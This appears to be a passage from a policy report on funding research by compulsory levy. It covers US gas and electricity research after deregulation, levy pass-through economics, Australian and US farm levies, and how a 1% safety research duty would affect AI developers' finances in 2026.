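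This is what one would expect from companies that have just begun to face competition. A monopoly utility loses nothing when a distant utility uses its research, but it might once the two compete. Managers told the auditors that some utilities and independent power producers contributed nothing to joint research, which gave them a cost advantage over the companies that contributed.

### Was it uncertainty or competition?

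The auditors' figures show when utilities cut research but cannot separate the effect of competition from other changes in the same years. States opened their electricity markets at different speeds, and Cohen and Sanyal (2005) used those differences to look for the cause of the cuts. Their paper, *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, covers about 190 investor-owned utilities from 1989 to 1997. It first estimates which utilities would do any research, and then how much those utilities would spend.

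In a simple comparison, utilities in states moving towards reform cut their research by about 18% more after 1992 than utilities elsewhere, though the estimate is imprecise. The economists then separated several aspects of reform. One was the probability that a state would fully deregulate, which they calculated from 1993 conditions such as electricity prices. Another was how far the state had actually gone, on a scale from 0 for no activity to 3 for a law letting customers choose their supplier.

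The average company spent about $5.3 million a year on research. A change from no prospect of deregulation to certainty was associated with a cut of about $2.6 million, but each further stage of actual reform was associated with an increase of about $1.7 million, or 32%. Research spending also rose by about 0.4% for each percentage point increase in the share of customers eligible to choose a supplier.

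Cohen and Sanyal concluded that uncertainty had caused most of the decline in research spending. A company that does not know which businesses it will own in five years has good reason to postpone long projects. Cohen and Sanyal expected research to recover once the new rules were clear, at least where it gave a company an advantage over its rivals.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. According to the paper's list of dates, Rhode Island was the only state where any households could choose a supplier before 1998, so the data cover almost no retail competition. The two main measures also overlap, because the probability of deregulation becomes 1 once a state passes its law, which makes their effects hard to separate. Finally, an earlier version of the work, covering the same years, found that further progress towards deregulation went with less research.

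*Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) covered 1990 to 2000, three more years than the same economists' earlier paper, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It again found that companies cut research early, sometimes merely because they expected reform. Spending recovered once the new structure became clear, as the earlier paper had predicted, but fell again when states enacted their laws. Stronger or nearer competition reduced it further. Overall, research spending fell by 78.6% after restructuring.

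The later study deserves more weight on the lasting effect of competition because it covers years in which some customers could switch suppliers. Its headline figure may still be too high. Cohen and Sanyal ended their earlier data in 1997 because large companies then began to sell their power stations and move research into separate businesses that did not have to file accounts with FERC. Research moved this way would look like a cut at the regulated utility, even if the laboratory stayed open.

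The 33% fall that the auditors found happened before those reorganisations, so it does not have this problem. The true decline was therefore probably at least a third and possibly much more. Uncertainty explains the timing of the first cuts well, but not why spending fell again after legislatures had settled the rules, unless much of that second fall came from accounting changes.

Spending on research with wide public benefits also fell. *The effect of deregulation on environmental research by electric utilities* (Sanyal, 2007), which covers 1990 to 2001, found that deregulation reduced utilities' spending on environmental research by 40%. Sanyal measured the restructuring of the industry separately and found no significant effect.

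### Less money, possibly better spent

Research spending also fell outside the United States. *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2005), a review of electricity reform around the world, found that private electricity companies in Japan had cut research after liberalisation. Government energy research budgets tended to fall in countries with extensive reforms, such as Britain and Spain, compared with countries that had reformed less, such as France. Liberalised companies were cutting all kinds of costs, but research fell much faster than total spending.

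Jamasb and Pollitt point to the break-up of large companies as one cause. Studies of American utilities estimate how much research rises when a company's size rises by 1%, with results from about 0.8% to 1.6%. At 1.5%, splitting a company into two equal halves would cut total research by about 29%, while at 0.84% the split would raise it by about 12%. The high estimates come mostly from data from around 1970, and more recent estimates for total research spending are close to 1% or slightly below. If the recent estimates are right, smaller companies alone would not account for the collapse.

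Companies also seem to have got more from the money they still spent. One study in the review found that large electricity and oil companies took out slightly more patents after liberalisation despite spending less on research, and that their equipment suppliers took out many more. Since equipment makers develop much of the technology that utilities use, the fall in utilities' own budgets may overstate the loss of innovation.

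But patents measure some kinds of research much better than others. Another study followed 17 former telephone monopolies in Europe, which published fewer scientific papers and filed more patents as competition approached and arrived. Jamasb and Pollitt infer that competition can improve applied work while weakening the basic research that later inventions depend on. They do not claim to know whether utilities spent too much on research before reform or too little afterwards.

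### Moving the charge to the wires

Competition reached only part of the electricity industry. Several companies can generate power or sell it to households, but it makes little sense for each to run its own wires down the same street. The local network therefore remained a monopoly, and a government could still collect research money through it.

A charge on the network is non-bypassable, meaning customers pay it whichever supplier they choose. If a household switches to a retailer that does no research, its power still arrives over the local company's wires, and the research charge stays on its bill. The new retailer gains no advantage over a rival that used to fund research, because neither bears the charge. A customer can avoid it only by using less electricity from the grid or leaving the grid.

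Some research managers and state officials suggested a national charge of this kind to the American auditors, partly to fund the Electric Power Research Institute. Many utility managers disliked any new charge on electricity but thought this one would be fairer than letting some companies contribute nothing. Rezendes noted that the gas surcharge was somewhat similar and had run into trouble because pipelines could reduce their payments when they gave discounts. A national electricity charge could work only if nobody could negotiate it away.

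Congress did not create a national charge, but California created its own. Its 1996 restructuring law, which opened the retail market in 1998, put a charge for public-interest research on the local distribution service that every grid customer still needed. Californians pay a similar charge today, and because a state agency controls most of the money, the programme doesn't depend on utilities wanting to do research.

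California later used a similar method for gas, and its experience shows that customers can still avoid a charge that the law describes as unavoidable. Some large customers took gas directly from interstate pipelines and never received a bill from a local utility. A law passed in 2000 required the state's tax board to collect the charge from them as well. The California Public Utilities Commission's proposed decision, *Opinion Regarding Implementation of Assembly Bill 1002, Establishing a Natural Gas Surcharge* (2004), asked the tax board to get customer lists from the pipelines and work out who was exempt.

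The proposed decision limited the gas research budget to $12 million in its first year. Each utility would set the rate by dividing its share of the programme costs by the volume of gas that non-exempt customers used, including gas from interstate pipelines. Two utilities argued that the charge was a tax, and two others called it a fee. The proposal left the question open because the law already listed who had to pay.

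Britain privatised its electricity industry in 1990 and introduced competition without any policy to support research. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) describes a decline in innovation after the reform and a later recovery. Between the decline and the recovery, the energy regulator created allowances that let network companies recover most of their research costs from customers. As in California, the money came from the part of the industry that had no competitors.

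### How far competition was the cause

The clearest evidence that competition undermined the funding comes from the gas industry. For more than a decade, pipelines passed the surcharge on to customers with little trouble. They began to resist it when customers could demand discounts, and the first two pipelines to leave both blamed competition. Pipelines metered their gas throughout, so measurement was not the difficulty.

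The shortage that had justified the institute was also over, and some members doubted the value of its work. Competition gave pipelines a reason to leave, and because membership was voluntary, they could escape the surcharge by resigning. A company under a legal duty to fund research could not. FERC proposed in 1997 to let pipelines resign but still make them collect the core charge, and the industry's opposition stopped the proposal from taking effect.

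California suggests that research funding can survive competition if the government collects it where customers have no alternative. The comparison with the gas surcharge is not conclusive, because the two programmes also differed politically. California's legislature created its charge, while the gas institute needed the continued agreement of pipelines, producers and large customers, who wanted different things from it. Even a surcharge that customers could not avoid could still have failed without a legislature's support.

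The electricity studies leave a larger gap. They show how utilities behaved when they were free to cut research, so they don't show what utilities would have done under a binding minimum. Companies would still have had to recover the cost. They might have raised prices if their rivals had the same duty, but otherwise they would have had the same reason as ANR and United to demand release from it.

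## Can a research levy work in a competitive industry?

The American gas surcharge failed after some pipelines escaped it while their rivals still had to pay. Farmers face more competition than pipelines did, and most have no influence over prices. Yet farmers in Australia and the United States pay compulsory research levies, some of which are decades old. Who ends up bearing the cost helps explain why these levies last.

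### The pass-through formula

Suppose a government charges sellers a fixed sum for every unit they sell. They may recover some of it through a higher price. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, give the standard modern account of how much. In a market where no single seller can influence the price, the share that customers bear is

*pass-through* = 1 / (1 + *demand elasticity* / *supply elasticity*).

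Demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when the amount they keep per unit falls by 1%. The side with the higher elasticity bears less of the levy.

If a product sells for $10, with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, pass-through is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. A levy of 30 cents then raises the price to $10.20 and leaves sellers with $9.90. Customers pay 2% more and buy 1% less. Sellers receive 1% less and produce 1% less, so the quantities still match. If customers had a good substitute and their elasticity were 2, pass-through would fall to a third, and sellers would bear 20 of the 30 cents.

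The result is the same whether the law requires the buyer or the seller to pay the levy. If buyers owed the 30 cents, they would offer sellers $9.90 and still pay $10.20 in all.

Sellers can pass on the whole levy if each extra unit costs the same to produce, however much the industry produces. Competition will already have pushed the price down to that cost, including a normal return on capital, so sellers have no spare profit to cover the levy. Some leave or produce less until the price has risen by the full 30 cents. This takes time, because a farmer with a crop in the ground will harvest it even at a low price. In the formula, constant costs mean that supply elasticity is infinite and pass-through is 1.

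### A monopolist may recover less

An unregulated monopolist can do worse than these competitive sellers. Suppose it can sell 100 units minus one for every dollar of its price, and each unit costs $20 to make. Its best price is $60, at which it sells 40 units and earns $1,600. A levy of $10 a unit raises its cost to $30. If it adds the whole levy to the price, it sells 30 units at $70 and earns $1,200. At $65 it sells 35 units and earns $1,225, the most it can earn with the levy. It therefore passes on half the levy and loses $375 in profit, more than the $350 the levy raises.

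A monopolist's 50% pass-through rate depends on straight-line demand, where each $1 price increase loses the same number of sales. If a 1% price increase always lost 2% of sales instead, the monopolist would charge double its cost, and a $10 levy would raise its price by $20. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, concludes that a wide range of pass-through rates is possible under both monopoly and perfect competition.

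ANEEL's tariff rule, and not monopoly alone, therefore lets Brazil's electricity distributors recover the full cost of the levy. A monopoly that owned the same wires but could set its own prices might have absorbed much of the cost.

Industries with a few competing sellers usually fall between these cases. With straight-line demand, constant unit costs and *n* identical companies that each decide how much to produce, pass-through is *n* / (*n* + 1). Two companies pass on 67% of a common cost, four 80% and nine 90%.

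Real industries do not always follow this pattern. *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that companies passed on more of their costs in more concentrated industries. An increase in concentration similar to that in the United States between 2005 and 2019 was associated with 27% more pass-through. The number of competitors in an industry is therefore not enough to predict who will pay.

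The effect on price also depends on the form of the charge. A duty of 1% of revenue would cost the monopolist in the example about 60 cents a unit, but its most profitable price would rise by only 10 cents. The duty takes the same share of revenue at any price, so the seller has little reason to change its price. If an extra unit cost nothing to make, the most profitable price would not change at all. Competitive sellers with constant unit costs would still pass on the whole duty, since they have no profit margin to pay it from.

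### When some sellers do not pay

So far every seller has owed the levy. Now suppose that all sellers have the same cost of $10 but only half of them owe the 30 cents. If the exempt half can supply the whole market, the price stays at $10, and the others lose 30 cents on each sale until they stop selling. If the exempt sellers are already producing all they can, customers still need the sellers who owe the levy, so the price rises to $10.30 and the exempt sellers keep the extra 30 cents. An exemption therefore does more harm the more the exempt sellers can expand.

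*Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks* (Muehlegger and Sweeney, 2017) measured this effect in American oil refining. During the fracking boom, some refineries gained access to cheap crude oil while others, often selling the same fuels in the same states, did not. The economists had confidential monthly data on each company's costs and prices from 2004 to 2015, so they could separate how a company's prices responded to its own costs from how they responded to its rivals' costs.

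They then applied their estimates to a hypothetical carbon tax that would cost refineries an average of $1.43 per barrel of oil they process.

| Who pays the tax | Average price rise per barrel | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| One refinery | $0.08 | 6% |
| The refinery and its regional competitors | $0.38 | 27% |
| All US refineries | $0.46 | 32% |
| All US refineries, with an equal tax on imports | $1.37 | 96% |

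If only one refinery paid the tax, it would absorb $1.35 a barrel. The industry's average margin at the time was about $3. If the tax were nationwide but didn't cover imported fuel, refineries would still bear two-thirds of the cost.

The 96% estimate is less certain than the estimates for smaller groups. Muehlegger and Sweeney used the world price of crude oil to represent foreign refiners' costs, but that price also rises when demand for fuel is strong, so some of the apparent pass-through could reflect demand. Still, the ranking of the four cases fits the theory, and other studies they cite found similar differences in pass-through between regional and industry-wide costs.

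The same tax rate would burden companies unequally because some refineries emit more carbon per barrel than others. As a result, 45% of the companies would raise their prices by more than the tax cost them, even with imports included, and the other 55% would bear part of the cost. A research levy could divide an industry in the same way if it burdened some companies more than their direct competitors.

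### How Australian farmers vote for a levy

Australia has more than 110 levies and charges on over 70 farm, fishery and forestry products, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *About the levy system*. In 2024–25 the government passed more than A$1 billion to the bodies that spend the money. Not all of it was for research, since levies also pay for marketing, pest and disease control, and chemical residue testing. Fifteen rural research and development corporations manage the research. Five are government bodies, and ten are companies owned by their industries.

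The government generally imposes a levy only when an industry asks for one. The department's *Guide to agricultural levy proposals* (2026) recommends a ballot for any new levy, with one vote for each person who would pay, however much they produce. A majority of those who vote is enough to carry the proposal. Growers then have at least 30 business days to object. The minister may still refuse, and parliament can overturn the regulation that creates the levy. Once the levy is in force, even growers who voted against it must pay.

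The industry must also explain why its members could not pay for the work themselves. The usual reason is that the benefits spread to everyone. About 76% of Australia's broadacre farms, which grow grain or graze livestock over large areas, have a turnover below A$1 million. Few of them could run a breeding programme, and one that did would struggle to stop its neighbours from benefiting. A voluntary fund would have the free-rider problem that William Hogan described to FERC.

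The department looks for a stage in the supply chain where a few businesses handle most of the product, so that it doesn't have to bill every farm. Sugarcane growers owe their levy when they sell cane to a processor or have it processed at a mill. The processor normally collects the money and sends it to the department with a return showing the amounts. A grower can avoid the levy by processing cane at home, but this isn't practical for a large sugar business.

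Many levies also exempt small producers, or food that farmers eat themselves. By the reasoning above, these exemptions do little damage, because a household with a few rows of cane can't expand enough to hold down the market price. They also save the cost of collecting tiny sums. Where imports matter more, the government can charge importers too.

An industry can set its levy as an amount per kilogram or animal, or as a percentage of the product's value. A fixed amount brings in steady money when prices fall, but inflation erodes its value. A percentage keeps up with prices and takes less from farmers in bad years, much like a revenue-share mandate. *Budget shows GRDC resources to surpass $1B* (Alsop, 2025) reports that the levy for most grain crops is about 1% of the value at the farm gate.

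### The government pays part of the bill

The Australian government generally pays half of a corporation's spending on eligible research, up to a limit of 0.5% of the average yearly value of the industry's production over three years. Below that limit, farmers who vote for a levy get two dollars of research for each dollar they contribute. If an industry produces A$2 billion a year, the limit is A$10 million. If its corporation spends A$20 million on eligible research, farmers and taxpayers contribute A$10 million each. If it spends A$30 million, taxpayers still contribute A$10 million and farmers pay the other A$20 million.

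This subsidy matters because many growers probably can't pass the levy on to buyers. Australian grain growers export much of their crop and compete with foreign growers who don't owe the levy, much like refineries that pay a tax that doesn't apply to imports. On wheat worth A$300 a tonne, a 1% levy costs A$3, and most of that is likely to come out of the grower's income.

Wheat growers don't recover the levy through the price, but it can still be worth paying if the research raises yields or cuts costs enough to gain them more than A$3 a tonne. Varieties bred for Australian soils and rainfall are also less useful to competitors abroad.

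The Grains Research and Development Corporation shows how large such a fund can become. Alsop reports a budget estimate of A$1.027 billion for its total resources in 2025–26, up from A$967 million a year earlier. Those figures include reserves from previous years, so the corporation spends far less than A$1 billion a year on research. The reserves protect long projects when a bad harvest reduces levy income.

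Compulsory levies have not replaced companies' own research in Australian agriculture. *Agricultural research and development (R&D) investment in Australia*, a report by ABARES, the government's agricultural economics bureau, puts total funding at A$3.0 billion in 2024–25. Since 2005–06, private funding has grown by 4.2% a year after inflation and public funding by 1.4%, though nobody knows what companies would have spent without the levies.

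### Does the research pay?

ABARES estimates in *Agricultural R&D investment on the rise* that each dollar spent on agricultural research in Australia generates about A$8 of gross value added, the value of farm output minus the materials and services used to produce it. The estimate covers all agricultural research, including work by universities and private companies, so it cannot show whether levy-funded research does better or worse than the rest.

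An average return is also a poor guide to the return on additional spending. A few very successful crop varieties could produce most of the gain while many projects produce nothing, so raising the levy might only fund more weak projects. These estimates also have to link today's output to research done many years earlier, and separate the effects of that research from those of weather, machinery and better management. ABARES is part of the department that runs the levy system, which is another reason to want independent estimates.

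The people who pay for the research also don't necessarily receive the A$8. Gross value added includes wages as well as farmers' profits. When research lowers every farmer's costs, competition can pass the saving on to customers, just as it passes on a levy. Farmers who sell at a world price keep more of the gain, because one country's extra output does little to lower that price.

The National Farmers' Federation, the country's main farm lobby, which represents farmers who pay the levies, backed the system in a submission to a government review of research. But the NFF (2025) wanted the government to keep matching the levies at the current level or higher, and farmers might feel differently about paying the whole cost.

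The submission also acknowledged that each corporation serves its own commodities, and that poor collaboration and complicated funding have at times held back large projects that cut across them. Cotton growers have a clear reason to pay for research on cotton pests, but less reason to pay for work on a problem they share with wheat, cattle and fruit growers, because most of the benefit would go to farmers who do not pay the cotton levy. The NFF thought collaboration had improved in recent years, but compulsory payment within each industry had not solved the free-rider problem between industries.

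The government has tried to control how the corporations spend the levies that farmers must pay. The department's *Research and development corporations* describes funding agreements, running from 2025 to 2034, that require each corporation to consult levy payers, work with other industries and show results. The agreements also restrict spending on farm politics. Without that restriction, growers could be financing campaigns against policies they support.

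### American levies and the right not to pay for speech

The United States has similar levies, which farmers call checkoffs, on products such as beef, pork, soybeans and eggs. Boards of producers, often joined by importers, spend the money under Department of Agriculture supervision. Soybean farmers pay 0.5% of the price they receive, which the first company to buy the beans deducts from their payment.

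Beef producers pay $1 for each animal they sell. Importers pay the same on live cattle and an equivalent amount on beef, so the levy gives foreign suppliers no advantage. Chicken producers do not owe it, and some customers will switch to chicken if beef becomes more expensive, but the effect is small because $1 is a tiny part of the price of a cow. Congress set the rate in 1985, and inflation has since cut its value by more than half.

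These programmes are weaker evidence for a research mandate than the Australian ones because much of their money pays for advertising, which raises a constitutional problem that research mostly avoids. The First Amendment protects people from having to pay for some kinds of speech they disagree with, and several producers went to court to avoid funding advertisements for their whole industry.

In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), the Supreme Court let the government charge Californian fruit growers for joint advertising, partly because a wider set of marketing rules already limited their freedom to compete. But in *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Court ruled for a mushroom grower that objected to paying for advertisements that promoted mushrooms in general. United Foods wanted customers to believe that its own mushrooms were better than other companies'. The Court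 noted that mushroom growers competed freely and that the levy paid for little except advertising.

In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court upheld the beef levy on different grounds. It treated the advertisements as the government's own speech, because Congress and the Secretary of Agriculture had set the campaign's message and the department had the final say over each advertisement. Citizens have no general right to withhold taxes because they dislike what the government says, and the majority thought a charge on one industry was no different. The dissenting justices objected that viewers could not tell the government was behind the campaign.

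The rulings leave much room for a research levy. A company that must do its own research does not have to pay for anyone else's opinions. A levy for laboratory work also looks legally safer than one for advertising, although neither case settled the point. The legal risk would grow if a private institute used the money to campaign for policies that some payers opposed. Government control over what the institute published would reduce that risk under *Johanns* but would also make the researchers less independent. It would be better to restrict the money to research, much as Australia's agreements restrict political spending.

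### What took the place of monopoly

Farm levies survive without a regulated tariff partly because they cover competitors equally, so no farmer can undercut the others by refusing to contribute. For the same reason, a levy needs to cover imports, at least where foreign suppliers could otherwise take over much of the market. Equal coverage does not guarantee that sellers will recover the money, as Australia's grain exporters show.

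Who collects a levy matters because a legal duty to pay does little if payers can easily avoid it. A sugar mill already weighs and pays for cane from many growers, and it sends the government money that the growers owe, so it has much less to gain than a grower from hiding a tonne of cane. The gas pipelines were good collectors for the same reason until discounting made them pay part of the surcharge themselves. Companies that calculate and pay their own levy would need closer inspection.

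Finally, the payers must be able to use the results. Every wheat grower can plant a better variety, so growers have a reason to vote for a levy even when they bear most of its cost. They would have much less reason if one large farm owned the variety and could keep it from the others. Sharing the results also helps answer the complaint that a levy forces companies to help their rivals, because the rivals' payments help those companies too.

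A research levy for AI safety would meet this last condition only in part. Developers could all adopt a better method for detecting deception in a model, and each would gain if it prevented an accident that would have turned the public against the industry. But much of the benefit would go to people outside the industry, just as research across many crops largely benefits farmers outside any one levy. Developers voting in their own interest would therefore probably choose too low a rate. A legislature would have to set a higher one, or taxpayers would have to pay part of the cost, as they do in Australia.

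## Could AI developers pass the cost on, and what if they make losses?

Brazil's electricity regulator, ANEEL, includes the cost of the research duty in the prices it sets for distributors. AI developers set their own prices, so a developer under a similar duty would have to recover the cost from customers who can buy from its rivals, or find the money elsewhere. How easily it could do that depends on its finances, which changed a great deal during 2026.

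### Prices and customers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete most directly at the frontier of AI. More than 1 billion people a week used OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic has concentrated on business customers. Google can build its Gemini models into its search engine, phones and office software, and it runs them on its own chips. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also train large models.

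Businesses mostly pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $4 for each million tokens its Opus 5.5 model read and $20 for each million it wrote. Sonnet 5.5 cost half as much, and Fable 5.1, meant for long and demanding projects, cost two and a half times as much. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private investment, bases its comparisons on a task in which the model reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000. At Anthropic's prices, that task would cost 24 cents on Sonnet, 48 cents on Opus and $1.20 on Fable. If Anthropic passed on all of a 1% revenue duty, the task would cost about half a cent more on Opus.

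Customers might never notice a surcharge, because the price of any given level of AI ability keeps falling. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin, Owen and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. Even if prices only halved each year, a 1% surcharge would raise the price to what it was about five days earlier. A developer could recover the cost of the duty by making its next price cut slightly smaller.

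An AI developer could pass the cost on only if its rivals did not undercut it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. She suggests that competitors' price cuts may have been one reason. A 1% duty on the third quarter's revenue would have been $170 million, less than a third of that reduction.

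Customers can switch between AI developers fairly easily. Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Still, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year before, so few of them can have wanted to leave. The largest customers have the most bargaining power. Five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and they could demand discounts much as factories did from American gas pipelines.

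### Competitors that would not owe the duty

An exempt competitor does the most harm when it sells the same product and can expand. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot released one of the largest, Kimi K3, in July 2026. American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer it on servers in the United States and do not keep customers' data, so businesses that distrust Chinese servers can still use it. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. A duty on American developers would not cover any of this business.

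The exempt supply could also grow quickly. A new oil refinery takes years to build, whereas a hosting company can copy a model's parameters at almost no cost and then needs only chips to run it. For routine work that several models do equally well, American developers would probably have to absorb most of the duty. In Muehlegger and Sweeney's estimates, American refineries recovered only about a third of a carbon tax when imported fuel was not taxed.

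But AI models differ from one another more than fuel from different refineries does. PitchBook therefore compares the cost of a finished task, which is the price of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries still costs 25% less than one that succeeds on the first, although PitchBook argues that it is no cheaper. It would cost more only if it needed more than four tries. However, the formula leaves out the time people spend finding mistakes. The 1/*p* average also holds only if attempts are independent, and a model that has misread a task once tends to misread it again.

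Customers who already pay several times as much for a better model are unlikely to leave over a 1% price increase. If a task costs 48 cents on Opus and 12 cents on an open-weight model, a 1% duty passed on in full would widen the gap from 36 cents to about 36.5. A 10% duty would widen it to about 41 cents, and more customers would start testing the alternative. So at low rates, exempting Chinese models would mainly cost developers money on their cheaper products.

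### Profit, cash flow and losses on paper

The specialist AI developers are no longer all unprofitable, though until recently that was a reasonable description of them. Epoch AI, a research group, cites projections from December 2025 in which Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The best evidence of the change comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and from the amendment it filed a week later.

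In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million. Operating profit is what remains after the costs of running the business, including research, but before financing costs. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

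The donation charge used no cash. Without it, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the quarter, which is correct only if the donation charge is excluded.

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months at $1.26 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Over the same period, the business took in $6.6 billion more cash than it paid out. The two results can differ because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, reduce profit without using cash.

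Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was $104.0 billion, but this is a poor measure of whether it could afford a research duty. About $94.3 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender provides $1 billion and the shares it could receive become worth $5 billion, the company owes something worth $5 billion and records a $4 billion loss, although it has paid nobody. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called the first half's $80.7 billion net loss one of the largest six-month losses any company had recorded. A government that excused companies with net losses from the duty would have excused Anthropic because investors thought it had become more valuable.

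Anthropic's promises to buy compute are a more serious constraint. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion before 2031 and the rest by 2045. At the third quarter's pace, a full year's revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the first year's commitments. The company therefore needs further growth or investors' money. So far it has raised money easily. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and in November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

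OpenAI has published no comparable accounts and has reportedly postponed its own share sale until 2027. In July 2026 Brookhart and colleagues put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $100 billion. Sacra estimates Anthropic's at $65 billion that month, which leaves roughly $35 billion for OpenAI. We can't tell from these estimates whether OpenAI makes a profit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company in October, mainly because of its AI business.

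Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google and Meta can pay for AI out of other businesses, mainly advertising. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion in its last financial year (Fortune, 2026). A 1% duty on all of that revenue would be about $4 billion, or 3% of profit, and a duty on AI revenue alone would be much smaller. Google could pay either from search advertising and leave its AI prices unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI would then find it harder to raise theirs, even though Google owed the same percentage. Google's rivalry with Anthropic has limits, since Google is also an investor in the company and expects to sell it at least $121.3 billion of computing services.

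### A 1% duty on two developers

Two hypothetical developers each have revenue of $20 billion and spend $10 billion on research. One makes a profit and the other a loss because their other costs differ. The government requires each to spend 1% of its revenue on safety research it would not otherwise have done.

| | Profitable developer | Loss-making developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion |
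| Research before the duty | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Other costs | $7 billion | $13 billion |
| Operating result before the duty | $3.0 billion profit | $3.0 billion loss |
| Cost of the duty | $200 million | $200 million |
| Result if customers pay all of it | $3.0 billion profit | $3.0 billion loss |
| Result if customers pay none of it | $2.8 billion profit | $3.2 billion loss |
| Result if the company cuts other research to pay for it | $3.0 billion profit | $3.0 billion loss |

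If customers will accept a price rise of about 1% without buying less, neither company loses anything. If they won't, the profitable company's shareholders lose $200 million, or 6.7% of operating profit. Taxpayers share that cost if the company can deduct it. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the government would lose $42 million in tax and shareholders $158 million.

The loss-making company has no profit to tax this year, so it must use its reserves or raise more money. Its $30 billion in the bank would have covered its losses for ten years, but with the duty it will last about nine years and four months. New investors may supply the extra $200 million, but they do not necessarily bear the cost. If they know about the duty, they will pay less for each share, leaving the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. New investors lose only if the government announces the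 duty after they have bought. People who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 would be in that position.

Either company could instead keep its profit or loss unchanged by cutting 2% of its other research. Supporters of a mandate would welcome cuts to capability research more than cuts to safety work that did not meet the legal definition. A company that already spent $200 million on qualifying research would not need to change anything.

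Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss in the third. A 1% duty would have taken $116 million, or 12%, of the second-quarter profit, about the same proportion that the hypothetical Brazilian distributor would lose if its regulator refused to adjust the tariff. In the third quarter, it would have increased the loss from $567 million to $737 million. Over the first nine months of the year, the duty would have cost $332 million, or 5% of the cash the business generated.

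One per cent of Anthropic's revenue is small compared with its research spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Applying Gan's figure of at least 73% for uses other than serving paying customers gives $6.5 billion. One per cent of revenue for the same months is $163 million, about 2.5% of that. The comparison is rough because it counts free users as research and leaves out researchers' pay.

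Campaigners who want a third of research budgets to go to safety are asking for far more than a 1% duty. A third of $6.5 billion is about $2.2 billion, or 13% of Anthropic's revenue in those six months. At that rate, the second-quarter bill would have been about $1.5 billion, more than the quarter's operating profit, though any safety research the company already did would count towards it. Anthropic could manage a 1% duty without passing the cost on, but at 13% it would have to raise prices, find more money from investors or greatly reduce other work.

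### When chips are scarce

If demand for compute still exceeds supply, the usual reasoning about competitive prices may not apply, because customers are bidding for a limited amount of service.

Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 million tasks a month, and at 50 cents each customers want exactly that many. A 1% duty costs the developer half a cent per task. It could raise the price to 50.5 cents, but some customers would drop out, leaving chips idle. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that a 1% price rise reduces token use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. The developer's revenue would therefore fall slightly, and because it has already paid for the chips, leaving some idle would save it almost nothing. It does better to keep the price at 50 cents and accept a smaller margin. In the pass-through formula, this means supply cannot respond to the price, so customers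 bear none of the levy.

This argument assumes that developers already charge as much as the shortage allows. Often they don't, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* in the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. When a popular model uses up the available chips, a developer can limit its users, raise prices or take compute from research. OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division in March 2025 after a craze for AI-made images brought a rush of new users. If customers are queuing at the current price, a developer can charge 1% more and still sell everything, so customers pay the duty after all. It could also keep a subscription at $20 a month but allow less use.

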